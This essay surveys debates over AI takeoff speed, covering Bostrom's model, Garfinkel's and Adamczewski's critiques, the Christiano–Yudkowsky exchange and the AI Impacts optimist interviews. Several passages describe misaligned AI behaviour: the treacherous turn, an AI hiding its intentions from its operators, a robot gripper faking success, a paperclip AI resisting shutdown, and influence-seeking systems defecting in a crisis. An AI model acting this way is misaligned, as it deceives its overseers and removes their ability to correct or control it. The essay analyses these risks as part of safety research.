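*Optimization power* is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. *Recalcitrance* is how hard the system is to improve, which can rise or fall. For example, a jigsaw puzzle is easy while you are finding the corners and edges, then gets harder, and gets easier again when few pieces are left.

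The formula is dI/dt = O/R, where *I* is intelligence, *O* is optimization power and *R* is recalcitrance. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, describes it as true by definition, and Bostrom calls it only qualitative until someone specifies how to measure the three quantities. It still helps show which assumptions lead to an intelligence explosion. In the table, each system starts with an intelligence of 1 and at first gains 1 per year.

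| Effort (O) | Recalcitrance (R) | dI/dt | Intelligence after t years | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + t | 999 years |
| I | 1 | I | e^t | 6.9 years |
| I | 1/I | I² | 1/(1 − t) | just under 1 year |

If a fixed team works on a problem that stays equally hard, intelligence grows linearly. If the system does the research itself, with effort proportional to its intelligence, growth is exponential. If each gain also makes the next one easier, intelligence reaches infinity at one year, so the assumptions must fail before then. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that economists usually cover such cases with one equation, in which growth depends on the current level raised to some power. Growth is exponential when *r*, the returns to research effort, is exactly 1, and reaches infinity in finite time when *r* is above 1.

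Bostrom gave a more realistic version of the blow-up. Suppose that people outside the system put in a constant effort *c*, and that its intelligence doubles every 18 months, which he thought was roughly the historical rate for better chips and software combined. Constant effort produces exponential growth only if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so R = 1/I. Now let the AI add its own effort:

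dI/dt = (c + I) × I

The AI eventually reaches what Bostrom called the *crossover*, where it contributes as much to its own improvement as everyone else does. From that point, its next doubling takes 7.5 months instead of 18, and it grows a thousandfold within 18 months, which would have taken about 15 years at the old rate. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration and expected physical limits to stop the process. The curve is smooth throughout, but anyone who extrapolated the old doubling time would be badly wrong within about a year.

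### Why improvement might get easier

Which case applies depends on recalcitrance around the human level, and Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low. Researchers might be missing a single insight, and finding it could take the AI from below human level to far above it. A human-level AI might also read fast enough to absorb the Library of Congress within a few weeks. Or it might run on modest hardware, in which case a project could buy far more. A program that runs on one PC could be scaled up thousands of times for about a million dollars. Bostrom called such unused resources an *overhang*. He also expected a promising project to attract more money and researchers, so effort would rise even before the crossover.

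Members of the reading group were not convinced. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why an AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Similarly, developers would probably have bought any cheap hardware earlier. Another commenter suggested that weaker systems might be unable to read at all, but admitted that this would leave the ability's sudden appearance unexplained. Later events favour the sceptics here, since developers trained language models on a large part of the public internet long before the models could do most human work.

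The post also illustrates how far away the crossover might be. Suppose Google made its search engine 10% faster and its employees spent 0.5% of their working time searching. Google would save 0.05% of its working time, and its next improvement would arrive very slightly sooner. For the feedback to matter, Google's products would have to do much of Google's work. Bostrom didn't claim to know how soon an AI would reach that stage, and he wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve was poorly understood and that nobody could exclude a slow takeoff.

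### From a fast takeoff to a single chance

To judge whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff with the likely gap between the leader and its nearest rival. In the historical cases he reviewed, rivals in strategically important technologies were typically a few months to a few years behind. A leader six months ahead would finish a week-long takeoff before its rival started, but the two would go through a thirty-year takeoff almost together. He thought a moderate takeoff might or might not give the leader a decisive advantage.

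The inference is weaker than it may look, because Bostrom concluded only that a fast *or moderate* takeoff was more likely than a slow one. The length of the takeoff also doesn't determine the size of the lead by itself, which depends heavily on whether growth accelerates towards the end. In his 18-month example, a rival on the same path but three months behind would have grown about eightfold when the leader had grown a thousandfold. With steady doubling every 18 months, the same rival would trail by only about 11%.

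Bostrom partly accepted Hanson's objection that innovations spread, since followers can copy a leader. He replied that a follower who falls too far behind may no longer understand the leader's innovations well enough to copy them, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company can, because it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe.

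The final step concerns the AI's goals. If the leading AI has harmful goals and is strong enough to dominate the world, people can't switch it off, repair it or build a better one. Bostrom wrote in his preface, "It also looks like we will only get one chance." Yudkowsky and Nate Soares returned to this idea in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Two of Bostrom's best-known claims don't depend on takeoff speed and apply whether an AI takes a day or a century to develop. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, so a very intelligent AI need not care about people. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same means, including their own survival, more resources and better technology. In the usual example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips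 resists being switched off because it would then make fewer of them. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat the danger that AI systems will seek power as an argument in its own right.

Takeoff speed matters when the argument moves from the claim that an AI might want to take power to the claim that one AI could take it, and that nobody would have learned enough from earlier failures to prevent it. Speed also affects what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to win. A slow takeoff would produce many weaker AIs, and some would probably attempt the turn too early and get caught.

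### Two audits from Bostrom's institute

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, became interested in AI risk by reading *Superintelligence*. In his talk to effective altruists, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that most of the published case for existential accidents consisted of that book and Yudkowsky's essays. The accident scenarios usually began with one system making a massive jump in ability, and he didn't think it was clear that anyone should expect such jumps. He also noted that there was little detailed criticism of the arguments. *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel's "How sure are we about this AI stuff?"* agrees that the field had "no good critics", because sceptical AI researchers thought the arguments too obviously wrong to be worth their time.

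In *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview published for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Garfinkel distinguished a jump *to* human-level AI from a jump *beyond* it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had argued at length that a human-level system would soon become superintelligent, but they often seemed to assume that such a system would appear in a world that AI had barely changed. Garfinkel called this the "brain in a box" scenario, borrowing Yudkowsky's phrase. He thought it more plausible that AI would take over more tasks each year. In that case, by the time one system could do everything a person can, it would already be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems would exist.

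Lempel asked whether the explosion might begin at the crossover, when one AI contributes more to AI research than all the others combined. Garfinkel replied that a single system could reach that position only after a large jump had already happened. He put the probability of a jump like those in the classic arguments below 10%, a number he called "somewhat made up". He said he would raise it if someone could show that AI development resembles the evolution of human intelligence, a comparison Yudkowsky had drawn in 2008.

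Garfinkel thought that gradual progress would help mainly because people would see problems coming and have weaker systems to practise on. Lempel raised the treacherous turn, in which a clever AI hides its intentions and so gives no warning. Garfinkel answered that people would notice clumsy deception before they faced competent deception. He recalled a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The example shows that training can reward the appearance of success and that people can catch this. It is weaker evidence that a remedy that works on a gripper would work on a system that understands the people testing it. Garfinkel expected some techniques to carry over if abilities grew continuously.

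In *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), written while he was at Bostrom's institute, Adamczewski examined how the arguments had changed since Bostrom's book. He identified three features of the older case: a focus on alignment, the assumption of a discontinuous jump, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. He held that the jump was crucial to the claims about decisive strategic advantage, the treacherous turn and the impossibility of learning by trial and error. Christiano and Grace had since dropped it but still worried that misaligned AIs would gradually take the future out of human hands. Other writers had also dropped the focus on alignment, and worried about misuse of AI, war between great powers or competition that erodes human values. Adamczewski thought that the newer arguments were less detailed, and that few of the risks unrelated to alignment were existential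 in scale.

"Discontinuity" is a slightly misleading name for Bostrom's premise, because growth in his model is smooth. His argument requires AI to improve too quickly for other projects to keep up or for people to learn from weaker systems. Someone could accept Adamczewski's account of what the premise supports and still expect AI to improve that quickly without any break in the trend.

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel warned of "justification drift", in which a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. He said this could be a sign of motivated reasoning. Adamczewski's findings fit that description, but new arguments don't show that the old ones were wrong, and the new ones may come from different people. One commenter on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* suggested that some people had always worried mainly about misuse and that the community had since grown to include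 them. Another defended the older view by saying that many who held it thought a discontinuity was perhaps less than 50% likely but still worth preparing for. If so, showing that a discontinuity is improbable doesn't refute their view unless the probability is very small.

A third commenter replied without assuming a sudden jump. He was confident that a 200-year takeoff would be slow enough, but less sure about anything shorter. He imagined decades of worsening accidents while countries disagreed about what to do, with some banning AI research and others accelerating it. People would have plenty of warning and still fail to act together. If that is realistic, a slow takeoff removes much less of the danger than Bostrom's argument suggests.

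Neither Bostrom nor Garfinkel gave the conditional probabilities that the crux test needs. Still, speed seems to matter a lot to Bostrom's conclusion, because his argument for a single winner, and so for a single chance, is weakest when takeoff is slow. Garfinkel would probably worry more if he expected a sudden jump, but he also questioned whether AI systems would have dangerous goals. He told Lempel that most possible aeroplane designs have at least one window open, but it would be a mistake to predict that engineers will build aeroplanes with open windows. Similarly, even if most possible goals are dangerous, the process that produces AI systems might favour safe ones. He and Bostrom could disagree about this even if they expected takeoff to last the same length of time.

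## Christiano's case for continuous takeoff, 2018

In February 2018, Paul Christiano and Katja Grace each published reasons to doubt that AI would advance in a sudden jump. Christiano (2018), then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Takeoff speeds* that AI would transform the world for several years before anyone built an AI that could overpower it. He wrote the essay for his personal blog. Grace's review of the arguments for a discontinuity around AGI was published by AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI that she ran.

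Christiano accepted much of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had claimed. He thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, and he didn't doubt that a superintelligence would be overwhelming. He disagreed with them about the period before superintelligence. He thought people who expected a fast takeoff pictured a world much like that of 2018, except that someone was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He expected weaker AI to have radically changed the world by then.

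### A definition in doublings

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. (He expected the same pattern at other scales, such as a doubling in eight years before a doubling in two.) The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise every takeoff would count as slow, since a growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending with that year.

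| Time for world output to double | Annual growth |
|---|---|
| 23 years | 3% (roughly the present rate) |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

If annual growth is 10%, 18%, 25% and 32% in successive years and then 100%, output slightly more than doubles in the first four years, so this is a slow takeoff. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 8% and 30% before the 100% year, output rises by only half in the first four years, so this is a fast takeoff, although the world economy has never grown by anything like 30% in a year.

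AI Impacts looked for precedents by asking whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The only apparent cases were one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably one between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By that standard, a fast takeoff would break a pattern that has held for about 5,000 years. But the early figures are little more than guesses, and people did nearly all the thinking throughout the period.

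Christiano's use of world output as the measure has drawn several objections. One is that AI could advance steadily and still fail his test for a slow takeoff. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* makes this point by dividing the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it doesn't. Suppose AI produces 0.1% of world output and its output grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. After four years, world output is only 75% higher, but in the fifth year it grows to almost two and a half times its previous level. AI's output follows the same trend throughout, yet this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, avoids part of the problem by counting the tasks that AI could readily do, whether or not businesses have started using it for them.

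The definition also ties speed to timelines. If superintelligence arrives within a year or two, while the economy is still growing at about 3%, there is almost no time for a four-year doubling first. So someone who expects superintelligence that soon, and expects it to double output within a year, more or less has to predict a fast takeoff in this sense, even if they think AI's abilities will improve smoothly.

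Yudkowsky objected to the framing too, in September 2021, when he commented on the essay section by section. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) contains his comments and the conversation that followed. Christiano had written that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous because it holds the date of superintelligence fixed. People who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect that date to be later, so they may expect large effects to start later than Yudkowsky does. He also rejected Christiano's description of the fast view, in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000%, and said he expected growth of about 5% until everyone suddenly died.

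### A slightly worse AI

Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, since that is easier. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, increasing economic growth and military capabilities almost as much as the better one would. For example, if an incredibly powerful AI would make the economy grow by 100% a year, a very powerful one might make it grow by 50%. He thought the two would probably arrive years apart, rather than months or decades.

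Christiano gave a commercial reason to expect a weaker but still transformative AI to come first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and earn enormous profits for six months. The argument assumes that impact rises fairly smoothly with investment.

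Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much impact. He argued that a system can contain 95% of the final technology and have far less than 95% of the effect. His examples included AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which used mostly familiar methods and still broke the trend in Go performance. He also argued that no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth 10% as much as Amazon. Similarly, no cryptocurrency with nearly all the ideas behind Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

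Amazon and Bitcoin are imperfect examples because both benefit from scale and from other people using them. A slightly worse rival may fail because customers prefer the leader, so its failure doesn't show that its product would have been useless had it come first. AlphaGo is a better example, though it broke a trend in a board game rather than in the economy.

Yudkowsky's better objection was that a smooth improvement in ability can cause an abrupt change in behaviour. He imagined an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. A slightly better AI that is confident of hiding everything can act on its plans. The improvement may have taken two hours, but the operators see a well-behaved system suddenly attack, as in the treacherous turn.

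Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI could double the world economy, because the obstacles were mostly legal and political. By 2021, people could design a vaccine in a day, and bureaucracy took up the rest of the time before its release. If governments cared that much about doubling world output, he wrote, they could open their borders and allow people to build more houses. Christiano had argued that current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and AI in between will take an intermediate time. Yudkowsky thought an AI would escape these delays all at once, when it became able to act without anyone's permission.

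So Christiano and Yudkowsky could agree about how AI's abilities would develop and still disagree about economic growth. The obstacles Yudkowsky described would make a four-year doubling of world output less likely, but they would apply less to weaker AI's effects on war, hacking or AI research. Christiano also used output as an indicator of those kinds of change, so important changes could have happened even if world output stayed flat.

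### Humans and chimpanzees

In 2008, Yudkowsky had pointed to the gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans, which have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago. If intelligence in general increases this abruptly, an AI might be nearly useless at one stage and transform the world soon afterwards.

Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill with technology. Natural selection favours individuals who leave more descendants, not skills that will only become useful many generations later. Passing knowledge on helps a group enormously but may do little for the individual who passes it on. It would therefore be unsurprising if a few simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at developing technology. AI companies, by contrast, would select for usefulness at every stage. Christiano thought progress on the quantity that people are optimizing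 is usually smooth, whereas other quantities often change abruptly.

He added that if you gave his explanation a probability *p* before looking at the evidence, and it predicts that humans would pull away from chimpanzees quickly, then seeing this happen can multiply the probability of any rival explanation by at most 1/*p*. This follows from Bayes' rule, because the probability of seeing humans pull away was at least *p*. If his explanation started at 50%, the evidence can at most double your confidence that intelligence is inherently prone to sudden jumps. If it started at 10%, the evidence could make you up to ten times as confident.

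Yudkowsky didn't dispute the rule but thought *p* should be low, because theories that explain away the few contradictory cases usually don't deserve high prior probabilities. He also thought Christiano had misidentified what the case showed. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and much the same brains could later build nuclear power plants. A fairly small number of genetic changes must therefore have opened up a huge range of skills at once, so such designs exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. He accepted that the path might look somewhat different when people deliberately aim for generality, but said Christiano had given no reason to think it would be smooth.

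Readers raised a version of the argument without chimpanzees. The brain of the mathematician John von Neumann was about the same size as an average person's, but he was much better at science. Christiano thought his reply still applied, but less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability. He also estimated that von Neumann was about four standard deviations above the average person, which in running would make him about 50% faster, and looked up how long people had taken to raise the land speed record by successive steps of 50%. Each step took roughly eight years, and would take less than a year if computing improves ten times as fast as ordinary industry. He admitted that this seemed to undermine his point and said he no longer thought the analogy was very good.

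Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, examined the exchange in more detail in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, because so much intellectual work depends on it. He asked whether simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at it, and whether humans will keep finding and making all the simple but powerful changes to their AI systems. He gave a 50% probability of "yes" to the first question and 30% to the second.

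He then considered why other animals have so little culture. He gave 45% probability to the explanation closest to Christiano's, that evolution doesn't select for culture directly. For example, language is useless to a lone speaker, and listeners might deceive or exploit one another. He gave 40% to the view that culture isn't much use until a species has strong general and social skills, and 15% to the view that it is too complex to evolve without them.

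The 40% view weakens the gradualist case because it allows a threshold that doesn't depend on what evolution selected for. Ngo cited experiments by Lewis and Laland suggesting that the value of culture rises steeply with the accuracy of copying. If each learner copies a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about 10 people on average before someone gets it wrong, since 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. At 95% it passes through about 20. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore let knowledge accumulate much faster, and an AI developer who selected for usefulness all along might see the same effect.

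Ngo also thought that developers might overlook something simple for years, as evolution may have done. For example, the field of AI largely dismissed neural networks after Minsky and Papert criticised early ones in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also struggle to train for what they want, and settle for tasks that are easy to measure, hoping the skills generalise. In that case they would be more like evolution than Christiano assumed.

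Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, defended Christiano in *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a discussion of Ngo's post. Shah imagined studying physics for years and then picking up abstract algebra very quickly because he needed it for general relativity. A graph of his algebra ability would jump suddenly, but it would be odd to call this an oversight in how he had learned algebra, because he had been trying to learn physics. Similarly, he said, it would be wrong to call evolution bad at selecting for culture, because it wasn't selecting for culture at all, whereas AI developers will be.

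Another commenter noticed that Ngo's probabilities seemed to imply much more doubt about Christiano than Ngo admitted. If Christiano needs "yes" to both questions, and they are independent, he is right with probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so Ngo should be 85% confident that the reply to the chimpanzee argument fails. But Shah and others thought a "yes" to the chimpanzee question might support a fast takeoff, since it means that simple changes can have enormous effects. Ngo answered that a point so many levels into the argument could do little to change his mind about takeoff. He was unsure that he was still asking the right question, and he had left out most of the relevant considerations.

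The disagreement is clearest in a thought experiment that Ngo proposed. In it, people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilization. Shah thought the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than our ancestors did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking they would not. AI development is more like this experiment than like natural evolution, and that favours Christiano. But even deliberate breeding could run into a threshold, so the argument about selection weakens the chimpanzee case without eliminating it.

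### The missing key insight

A jump could also happen if researchers lacked one essential idea. Systems without it would be mediocre however much anyone spent on them, and the first system with it would be far ahead. Christiano called this idea the "secret sauce". He thought such ideas were uncommon in the history of technology, and said that past applications of AI, which seemed the closest comparison to AGI, had depended relatively little on key insights. He asked people who disagreed for their best historical examples.

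Yudkowsky's examples of sudden jumps were fission weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, a DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their successful aeroplane, but none flew 80% as well. AlphaFold 2 astonished specialists even though its predecessor had already surprised them. Yudkowsky thought AlphaFold 2 had an advantage partly because only DeepMind knew how to combine so many known pieces. If so, a jump could come from one organisation's skill at putting such pieces together, without any single insight.

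A reader suggested looking at algorithms, where one idea can turn an impractical calculation into an easy one. Christiano said he would at least be more sympathetic to the fast view if anyone found such an advance that made typical problems of its time a hundred times faster to solve, with significant economic effects. Another reader offered Strassen's matrix multiplication method, which needs fewer steps than the textbook method when the matrices are large enough. Christiano replied that it is slower for most matrices of reasonable size, including every matrix that computers could handle in the 1970s. Even decades later, the gains were small.

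In 2018, AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments for a discontinuity in AI, including the chimpanzee argument and self-improvement. It found none strong enough to make a large jump in AI much more likely than in other technologies, where such jumps are rare, though it called the question open. To find out how often technology jumps, AI Impacts researchers also conducted a larger study, updated in 2020, of nearly forty historical trends, such as the height of buildings, the power of explosives and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They measured each new record in years of past progress, the measure Grace used.

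They found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century of progress on at least one measure, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten included the first nuclear weapons, the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic and a ceramic that superconducts at a much higher temperature than any previously known material. People had suggested many of the cases as likely jumps, so large jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole than in this collection.

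These results support Christiano's claim that jumps are uncommon, but the exceptions include some important inventions. The study also measured narrow quantities, such as explosive power for a given weight. A jump in one of these needn't cause a jump in the economy, which Christiano uses to define takeoff speed.

Ngo doubted that other technologies were a good guide, because AI depends so heavily on computing power, which has been getting exponentially cheaper. If insight and computing power substitute for each other, steady growth in computing smooths out the effect of irregular discoveries. If each makes the other more valuable, that growth exaggerates the effect. For example, if researchers miss a good idea for five years while the available computing power grows thirtyfold, whoever finds it can immediately apply it with thirty times as much computing. Ngo was very uncertain which case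 held but guessed that AI had moved from the first towards the second, as researchers relied less on specialist knowledge and more on scale. He suggested comparing AI with fields that rely on DNA sequencing, which has also become exponentially cheaper.

### Universality

Christiano also considered a threshold he called *universality*, beyond which a system could, given enough time, go on learning by itself to arbitrarily high levels of ability. He did not expect weak AI to be like a handicapped human whose handicap shrinks until the AI suddenly becomes universal and takes off, because designers make trade-offs. If universality is very useful, they will sacrifice speed or money to get it early, so the first universal systems will be slow and weak. He suspected that researchers could already build one in 2018 but didn't bother because it would perform so badly.

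Yudkowsky found it very plausible that the first universal AI would be less sophisticated than a human. But he thought Christiano still had most of the argument to make, since he also needed to show that AI would spend several years able to double the economy but not yet able to take over. Once a universal system existed, a company might run it with a hundred times as much computing power. The system might also have superhuman skills that our ancestors lacked, such as perfect arithmetic or the ability to master Go in a day of self-play.

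Members of an AI safety reading group doubted that developers could make this trade-off. If nobody yet knows how to make a system universal, accepting a slower program won't help developers do it. Christiano said that his reason for thinking universality was already possible was too complicated to explain in the essay, and that his case didn't depend on it. The trade-off therefore weakens the argument for a sudden threshold only if researchers come to understand universality gradually, and he doesn't show in the essay that they will.

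### Self-improvement and the reactor

Christiano applied his general argument to self-improvement, saying that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The *multiplication factor* is the average number of neutrons in one generation per neutron in the previous generation. The reaction dies out if this factor is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

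| Multiplication factor | Neutrons after 1,000 generations | Neutrons after 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 | 22,000 |

Each row starts with one unit of neutrons. The factors 0.999 and 1.001 differ by only 0.2%, but after 10,000 generations one result is nearly 500 million times the other. A designer could raise the factor in tiny, regular steps and see almost nothing happen until it passed 1. Yudkowsky argued that AI's ability to improve itself could rise just as smoothly, with equally abrupt results. The returns to research effort, *r*, have a similar threshold at 1.

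The analogy refutes the claim that small changes in a feedback loop always have small effects, but it doesn't show how much time people have, which also depends on the length of a generation. In a typical power reactor, 10,000 generations of prompt neutrons would pass in about a second or less. But a small share of neutrons emerge seconds after the atoms split, and at a factor of 1.001 they slow growth so that power takes about a minute to triple, which is why operators can control reactors. If each generation of AI needs a three-month training run, 10,000 generations would take 2,500 years, so a fast takeoff would need much larger gains per generation or much shorter cycles.

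Yudkowsky expected short cycles of self-improvement. He noted that humans had taken about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI. Because that is almost no time on an evolutionary scale, he thought a mediocre self-improver might precede a great one by only a month, or even an hour. Christiano's argument depends on a gap of several years. Knowing that the mediocre one comes first doesn't determine the length of the gap, so they needed evidence about how quickly returns to research change and how long each improvement takes.

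### The long wait for an answer

People who expected a fast takeoff wrote little in reply to Christiano's essay before Yudkowsky's comments. Many readers found the essay persuasive, especially its discussion of chimpanzees. One reader moved away from Christiano's view because they had expected stronger arguments. Christiano answered that people who already know his views should move away from them about half the time when they hear his arguments.

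In 2019 a reader on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, asked whether anyone had rebutted the arguments of Christiano or AI Impacts. Another reader accepted the arguments but hadn't fully changed their mind, because many people still disagreed. Someone linked to earlier discussions, but a reader who looked through them found mostly clarifications, disputes about terms, and unsupported intuitions. An employee of MIRI said its researchers hadn't had time to write a thorough response and that their silence didn't mean they agreed.

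In short comments, MIRI's Nate Soares said people usually misunderstood him when they described his view as a "discontinuity". He expected people to build AI in different ways, and some of the new systems to improve far more steeply than the old ones from the start. DeepMind, for example, had rebuilt AlphaGo's design to make AlphaZero, rather than simply training AlphaGo more. Soares didn't think the central question was whether one AI would leap ahead while it was learning. Grace replied that she also meant one system doing much better than its predecessor, not jumps in the training of a single system. They agreed more about the meaning of the word than the debate suggested, but still disagreed about how likely such improvements were.

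Another commenter asked why a fast takeoff needed a discontinuity at all. The question is fair, because growth in Bostrom's model is smooth. To answer it, Christiano has to show that growth will be both smooth and slow enough for rivals to keep up.

Even so, Christiano became the main defender of gradualism. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes Christiano's essay as revisiting some of Hanson's old arguments and adding new ones. Christiano thought many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as that minds are messy and have lots of parts, were irrelevant to the conclusion and distracted from the best argument for it.

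### Gradualism without optimism

Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and he did not think a slow one would be safe. In a slow takeoff, he expected people to have some time to try out safety methods and policymakers to have time to respond. But they would have to do this within a few years in a rapidly changing world, and he thought people could easily fail if they hadn't prepared.

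Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could cause a catastrophe without a sudden takeover by one system. In one, people use AI to pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the goals they care about. It is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime. As AI does more of the work, companies and governments get better at improving the numbers, while people understand less of what is happening and gradually lose the ability to change course.

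In the other story, training produces some systems that seek influence, because behaving well is a good way to gain influence. Such systems could spread through the economy while they seem useful. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, some of them might stop cooperating, and others might follow until people could no longer regain control. The final collapse could be quick even though AI had spread through society slowly. Both stories depend on weaker AI having large effects first, as gradualists expect.

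A commenter on the 2018 essay argued that a slow takeoff might be worse in some respects. After a fast takeoff, an AI that shares human goals only has to stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. After a slow one, several powerful AIs might already exist, and the friendly ones would have to compete with the others while spending some of their effort on staying safe. Christiano agreed that neither case was strictly easier, since some plans work only if takeoff is slow and others only if it is fast.

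Others thought that extra time would not be enough even in the best conditions. A commenter on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* imagined a very careful project with a lead of several years, and expected its systems to keep failing safety tests for reasons the researchers couldn't fix. The project would then lose its lead, ignore some of the tests, or patch each failure until a system found a way around the patches. Someone with this view would assign a high probability to catastrophe whether takeoff was slow or fast.

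Yudkowsky made the same point about his own view in 2021. In a scenario he invented, a company uses fairly crude AI to persuade voters to open borders and allow more housing, and world output doubles over four years before anyone builds AGI. This would meet Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, but Yudkowsky responded, "SO WHAT. EVERYONE STILL DIES." Being wrong about growth would hardly have changed his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so takeoff speed was not a crux for him.

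Ngo thought that even completely settling the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky would make relatively little difference to AI safety work. Christiano's slow takeoff was much faster than any mainstream forecast, and Ngo suggested calling both men's positions fast. He would rather people compared them with a view he attributed to Hanson, that AGI would merely move the world onto a steeper exponential growth path.

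## Four optimists interviewed, 2019–2020

In August and September 2019, AI Impacts interviewed Christiano, Shah, Hanson and Adam Gleave about why advanced AI might turn out safe even without special effort. Gleave, like Shah, was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Asya Bergal and Robert Long did most of the interviews and also spoke to the computer scientist Ernest Davis. They had picked people who were relatively optimistic (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*), so the agreement among the four is weak evidence of what researchers in general believed. Their reasons are more informative, because they show how much of the optimism depended on takeoff speed.

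The numbers are rough. In a comment under *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, the interviewers said they hadn't planned to publish the conversations. Christiano warned them that his numbers would all be different if they asked him again.

### Reasons that need gradual progress

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah guessed there was about a 90% chance that AI would not drive humanity extinct by working against it, even if the AI safety field vanished, leaving only its existing work and some conscientious researchers. His biggest reason was that he expected a gradual takeoff. He thought weaker systems would fail in ways that people would survive, and that researchers would find the cause of each failure instead of patching the symptom and releasing the system again. For example, once someone noticed that AI systems weren't very fair, much research on fairness followed.

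Bergal asked whether people might misread the warning by mistaking an AI that was trying to deceive its makers for one that had merely met unfamiliar data. Shah thought that extinction would almost certainly involve deception, and said he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier, weaker system deceiving people. Fairness is an imperfect precedent for this, since an unfair system doesn't try to hide its unfairness.

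Hanson also expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late, and thought most of the effort should wait until people knew more, according to the summary in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*. As in 2008, he thought early work made sense mainly if AI arrived very quickly and in one place, because then "the only chance you have is before that point." He added that many people had since moved away from this scenario without offering another reason to start early.

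Christiano's version depends more on small steps than on time. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he imagined breeding a docile, friendly animal modestly smarter than humans, and thought this might well work. As he understood MIRI's researchers, they doubted that such an animal would stay friendly through radical changes in its intelligence. He answered that it wouldn't have to, because it could help people breed a slightly smarter animal that was still friendly, and that animal could help with the next. The steps could come quickly, but the plan fails if one of them is enormous.

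### Reasons that don't

Christiano based his optimism on what he called "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a last chance to escape harm. He thought there might be no real alignment problem. If there is one, people might cope by trial and error, solve it on paper beforehand, or decline to build an AI that would destroy everything they value. Even an AI with the wrong goals might not be that bad, though he gave this little weight. He estimated that the risk of failing to align AI lowered the future's expected value by about 10%, and by more if AI came soon. This estimate excluded other dangers from AI, such as misuse.

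Christiano put the odds that a serious problem exists at about two to one, and the chance of a complete solution on paper at a third or more. If these are independent, the chance that there is a problem and nobody solves it on paper is at most 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44%. To bring the risk down to 10%, the other ways of avoiding disaster must work more than three quarters of the time. Christiano noted that these outcomes aren't independent, because incompetent people would be more likely both to miss the solution and to build the dangerous system anyway, though a little success in each area could add up.

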